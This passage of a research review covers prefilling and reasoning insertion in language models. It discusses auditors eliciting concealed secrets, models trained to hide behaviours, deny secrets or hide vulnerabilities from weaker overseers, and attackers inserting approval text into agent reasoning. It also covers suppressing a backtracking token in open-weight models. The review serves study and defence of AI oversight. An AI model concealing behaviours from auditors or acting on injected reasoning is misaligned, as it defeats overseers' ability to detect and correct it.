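The larger Qwen2.5 model changed its answer about twice as often as the smaller one, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the best reasoner in the table, almost never did. The evidence on size is thin, since the two Qwen2.5 models' gains amount to only two and three answers over three runs. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had fewer mistakes left to correct and had usually checked its work already. In Tsui's experiments, by contrast, "Wait" helped Qwen3 models recover when they had just been made to state an error and hadn't yet reconsidered it.

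Repeating the word can do harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three R1-Distill models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one case, accuracy climbed from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then sank to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. They suggest that extra thinking mainly spreads a model's answers out. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line with variance σ², the reward is a bell curve of variance ρ² around the right answer, and d is the distance between the two centres. The expected reward is then proportional to

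exp[ −d² / (2(σ² + ρ²)) ] / √(σ² + ρ²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best spread of σ² = d² − ρ². A model whose answers centre far from the truth gains from more variety until it reaches that spread. If d is smaller than ρ, any added variety hurts. On this account, "Wait" should help strong models least, as in Wu's table, though the account leaves out the possibility that a model detects a specific mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether the method would help models trained with reinforcement learning.

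### Openings that bring out what a model withholds

An easy way for auditors to check whether a model is concealing something is to start its reply with words that begin to reveal it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt. Gemma models with 9 billion parameters either answered as if they knew the user's gender or gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. When the trained model's reply started with an opening such as "My secret is:", the guesses were right over 90% of the time for both the instruction and the gender. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. The opening worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed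 that word in English, and asking for it in another language helped. The large and small models kept different kinds of secret, so the experiment can't show which size reveals its secrets more readily.

Those secrets were artificial, whereas *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models whose developer had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Starting the answer with a restatement of the question reduced refusals and brought out more true facts in both a 32-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, but in the smaller model it also increased the number of false statements. The two models don't give a clean comparison of sizes, because the smaller one kept writing a reasoning trace even when the researchers closed the reasoning block.

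Casademunt and colleagues tested three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, with a related method that had done better on Qwen3. They gave each model a plain document, with no turn markers, in which a censored AI has just answered a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. All three models had honesty scores below 30% by default and became considerably more truthful with this prefix. The prefix changed the implied author, and these capable models followed it. Casademunt and colleagues did not try ordinary answer openings on these models.

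Models trained not to confess a hidden behaviour are harder to get a confession from. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained these models not to confess, using prompts and openings that had previously drawn confessions, and the confession rate also fell on openings the models hadn't seen. An investigating agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs by ordinary conversation. Letting it write openings one by one didn't help, but its success rose to 51.6% when another model generated many varied openings for it. Scaffolded tools such as this helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and little with models that had learned from example conversations and then undergone the stronger training against confession.

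Auditors still use the technique. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes it as a comparison method, with openings such as "Honestly, the real reason I do this is". Almost any model will finish that sentence with a reason, true or not, so the researchers also asked control models the same questions. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues built a model that hides software vulnerabilities from a weaker overseer and resists repeated prompting. They tested prompts, random changes to the weights and further training, but not prefills, so it is unknown whether a prefill would get the model to reveal the vulnerabilities.

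Auditors can't always write the opening of a model's answer (prefilling). *Spilling the Beans* (2025) compared prefilling with training models to report their own hidden goals, but OpenAI's interface didn't support prefilling. On that interface, the researchers had to insert complete earlier turns into the conversation instead, which they regard as a weaker method.

### Training a model to abandon its own text

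*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early success at teaching models to recover from their mistakes. The method has a model attempt each problem twice and trains it on those attempts with reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the trained model's second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. Much of the benefit came from a drop in how often it changed right answers to wrong ones, from 15.8% to 1.4%.

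The training also raised the model's score at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from 47.3% to 60.6%. GPT-3.5 scored 43% on the same test and GPT-4 scored 63.2%, so the gain was about two-thirds of the gap between those two models. Ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers did nearly as well at repairing those programs, which the model hadn't written, but it made the model worse at correcting its own mistakes.

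Developers can train models to retract unsafe text they have already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to write a special reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then starts again. The unsafe part stays in its context, where it can help the model avoid repeating the problem, but the software removes it before the user sees the answer. The new answers were almost always safe. A full restart discards acceptable text when only one sentence in several pages is unsafe, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains models to return to any earlier point. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains the model to output the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. To create the training data, the researchers inserted harmful passages into safe answers at points where the passages fit the surrounding text.

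Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prevent it from generating the reset token. The token therefore protects hosted models better than downloaded ones, unless the model can also abandon a bad prefix in ordinary words.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to abandon a bad line of reasoning by starting them partway through one. Their training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, they began the model's reasoning with up to 500 words that pointed the wrong way. These words came from a weakly trained 7-billion-parameter model reasoning towards compliance for the harmful requests, and from a copy of that model trained to be overcautious for the harmless ones. For example, the reasoning might begin by deciding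 to refuse a question about how to kill a Python process.

The model then wrote 16 continuations, and the training compared their final answers in the usual way. The update applied only to tokens after the inserted words, so the model was never rewarded or penalised for text it didn't write. The method discarded a prompt if all 16 continuations failed or all did well, since neither case shows what separates a rescue from a failure.

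The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The flawed opening in the test came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scores are averages over three runs, which is why those for the untrained 14-billion-parameter model differ slightly from the earlier table's.

| Model and training | Safe, no opening | Safe, flawed opening | Share of safe answers lost |
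|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion: before | 57.8% | 45.1% | 22% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 18% |
| With flawed openings | 99.7% | 98.7% | 1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion: before | 68.7% | 49.2% | 28% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 80.5% | 19% |
| With flawed openings | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1% |

Ordinary training made both models far safer but barely reduced the share of safe answers lost to a flawed opening. Training that included flawed openings almost eliminated that loss.

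These gains are large compared with the differences between model sizes. Before training, the five R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, gave safe answers after the same flawed opening in 13% to 48% of cases, a range of 34 points. The full training raised the rate by 54 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 49 for the 14-billion one, leaving them less than a point apart. The flawed openings used in training account for 18 to 19 points of each gain, while the two models started 4 points apart. The training results cover only safety in models of at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how the effects of training and size compare for mathematical errors or in frontier models.

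The models seem to have learned more than the surface features of the inserted text. A small Qwen3 model did equally well when the openings it was trained on came from a Llama model. In tests with flawed openings, 69% of the first signs of reconsideration came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model wasn't just reacting to the point where the insertion stopped. When an attacker replaced the whole reasoning trace and the model had to answer at once, both trained models still gave safe answers over 96% of the time. Other kinds of attack succeeded more often. Requests disguised as programming tasks still got harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model in 15% to 21% of cases, roughly half the rate after ordinary training.

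The method requires a moderate amount of extra work. Training took 32 graphics processors for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, as such training would anyway, but the openings also had to be prepared. Answers didn't get much longer, and mathematics scores held up. However, when every harmful request in training had a flawed opening, the model didn't learn to begin safely by itself. A higher proportion of flawed openings also made it less helpful on harmless requests.

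### Keeping the corrections

A company might supervise a coding agent by writing into its reasoning. A monitor could insert "This file belongs to another customer, so I should stop", but an attacker with the same access could insert "The owner has approved this, so I can go on". A model that treats all inserted text alike will either obey both or ignore both.

If following a good insertion brings a benefit B, and following a bad one does harm L, the model should follow a text only when

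P(good | text, setting) > L / (B + L)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the model should be more than 90% sure. Almost every insertion in a company's own monitoring system might meet that threshold, but the same words on a public interface might not. The training problem is to find evidence that reliably raises or lowers this probability.

Style is poor evidence of whether a model should leave a prefix. Wang and colleagues found that style mainly determines whether models say a passage is foreign, and an attacker with samples of a model's writing can imitate its style. A model that relied on style would also ignore an honest supervisor who didn't imitate it. Agreement with the model's own preferences had more to do with whether models turned away, but it is worse evidence. A correction matters most when the model prefers the wrong thing, so a model that keeps only the text it agrees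 with can't be corrected. Auditors face this problem with the AuditBench models, whose developers taught them to avoid the continuations an auditor needs.

Rewarding models for their results is more promising. The two-attempt training rewarded correct final answers, and the model became more likely to abandon wrong work and less likely to abandon right work. Peng and colleagues' models also improved on both counts. The 8-billion-parameter model gave helpful answers to 91.9% of one set of harmless questions, compared with 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can therefore make a model selective about which openings it follows, when the reward reflects which ones it should follow.

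But the reward has to reflect what the overseer knows. Peng and colleagues trained models to override a cautious thought whenever the request looks harmless. An overseer who has seen something outside the conversation, such as a warning about this particular user, might insert nearly the same thought for a good reason, and the training would push the model to override it.

Adding good openings to the training data may not be a simple remedy. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on harmful requests with openings of safe reasoning instead of unsafe reasoning, it ended up less safe than with no openings, apparently because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning it was given. They tested the two kinds of opening separately, so a mixture might still work. Cheng and colleagues instead taught a model to start over after rejecting a draft, and it then made worse use of correct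 drafts. Some reasoning models discard good text without any such training. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three of them correct solutions to AIME problems, and the models often kept reasoning past the solution to a wrong answer.

When two insertions are equally plausible, a model can tell them apart only by their origin. A hosted service can reserve a marked channel for corrections, block everyone else from writing to it, and train the model to trust that channel while judging text in its own turn on its merits. This wouldn't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can also write the markers. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* recommends that companies weigh the gain in usability against the security risk before letting customers edit a model's reasoning.

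A fair test would train three copies of one model: one with flawed openings only, one with a mixture of flawed and helpful openings, and one with a marked channel for corrections. It would then measure how often each copy follows attacks and how often it accepts corrections that weren't in its training, including some whose reasons aren't visible to it. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether stronger models need less training to distinguish attacks from corrections, or just become better at defending their existing preferences.
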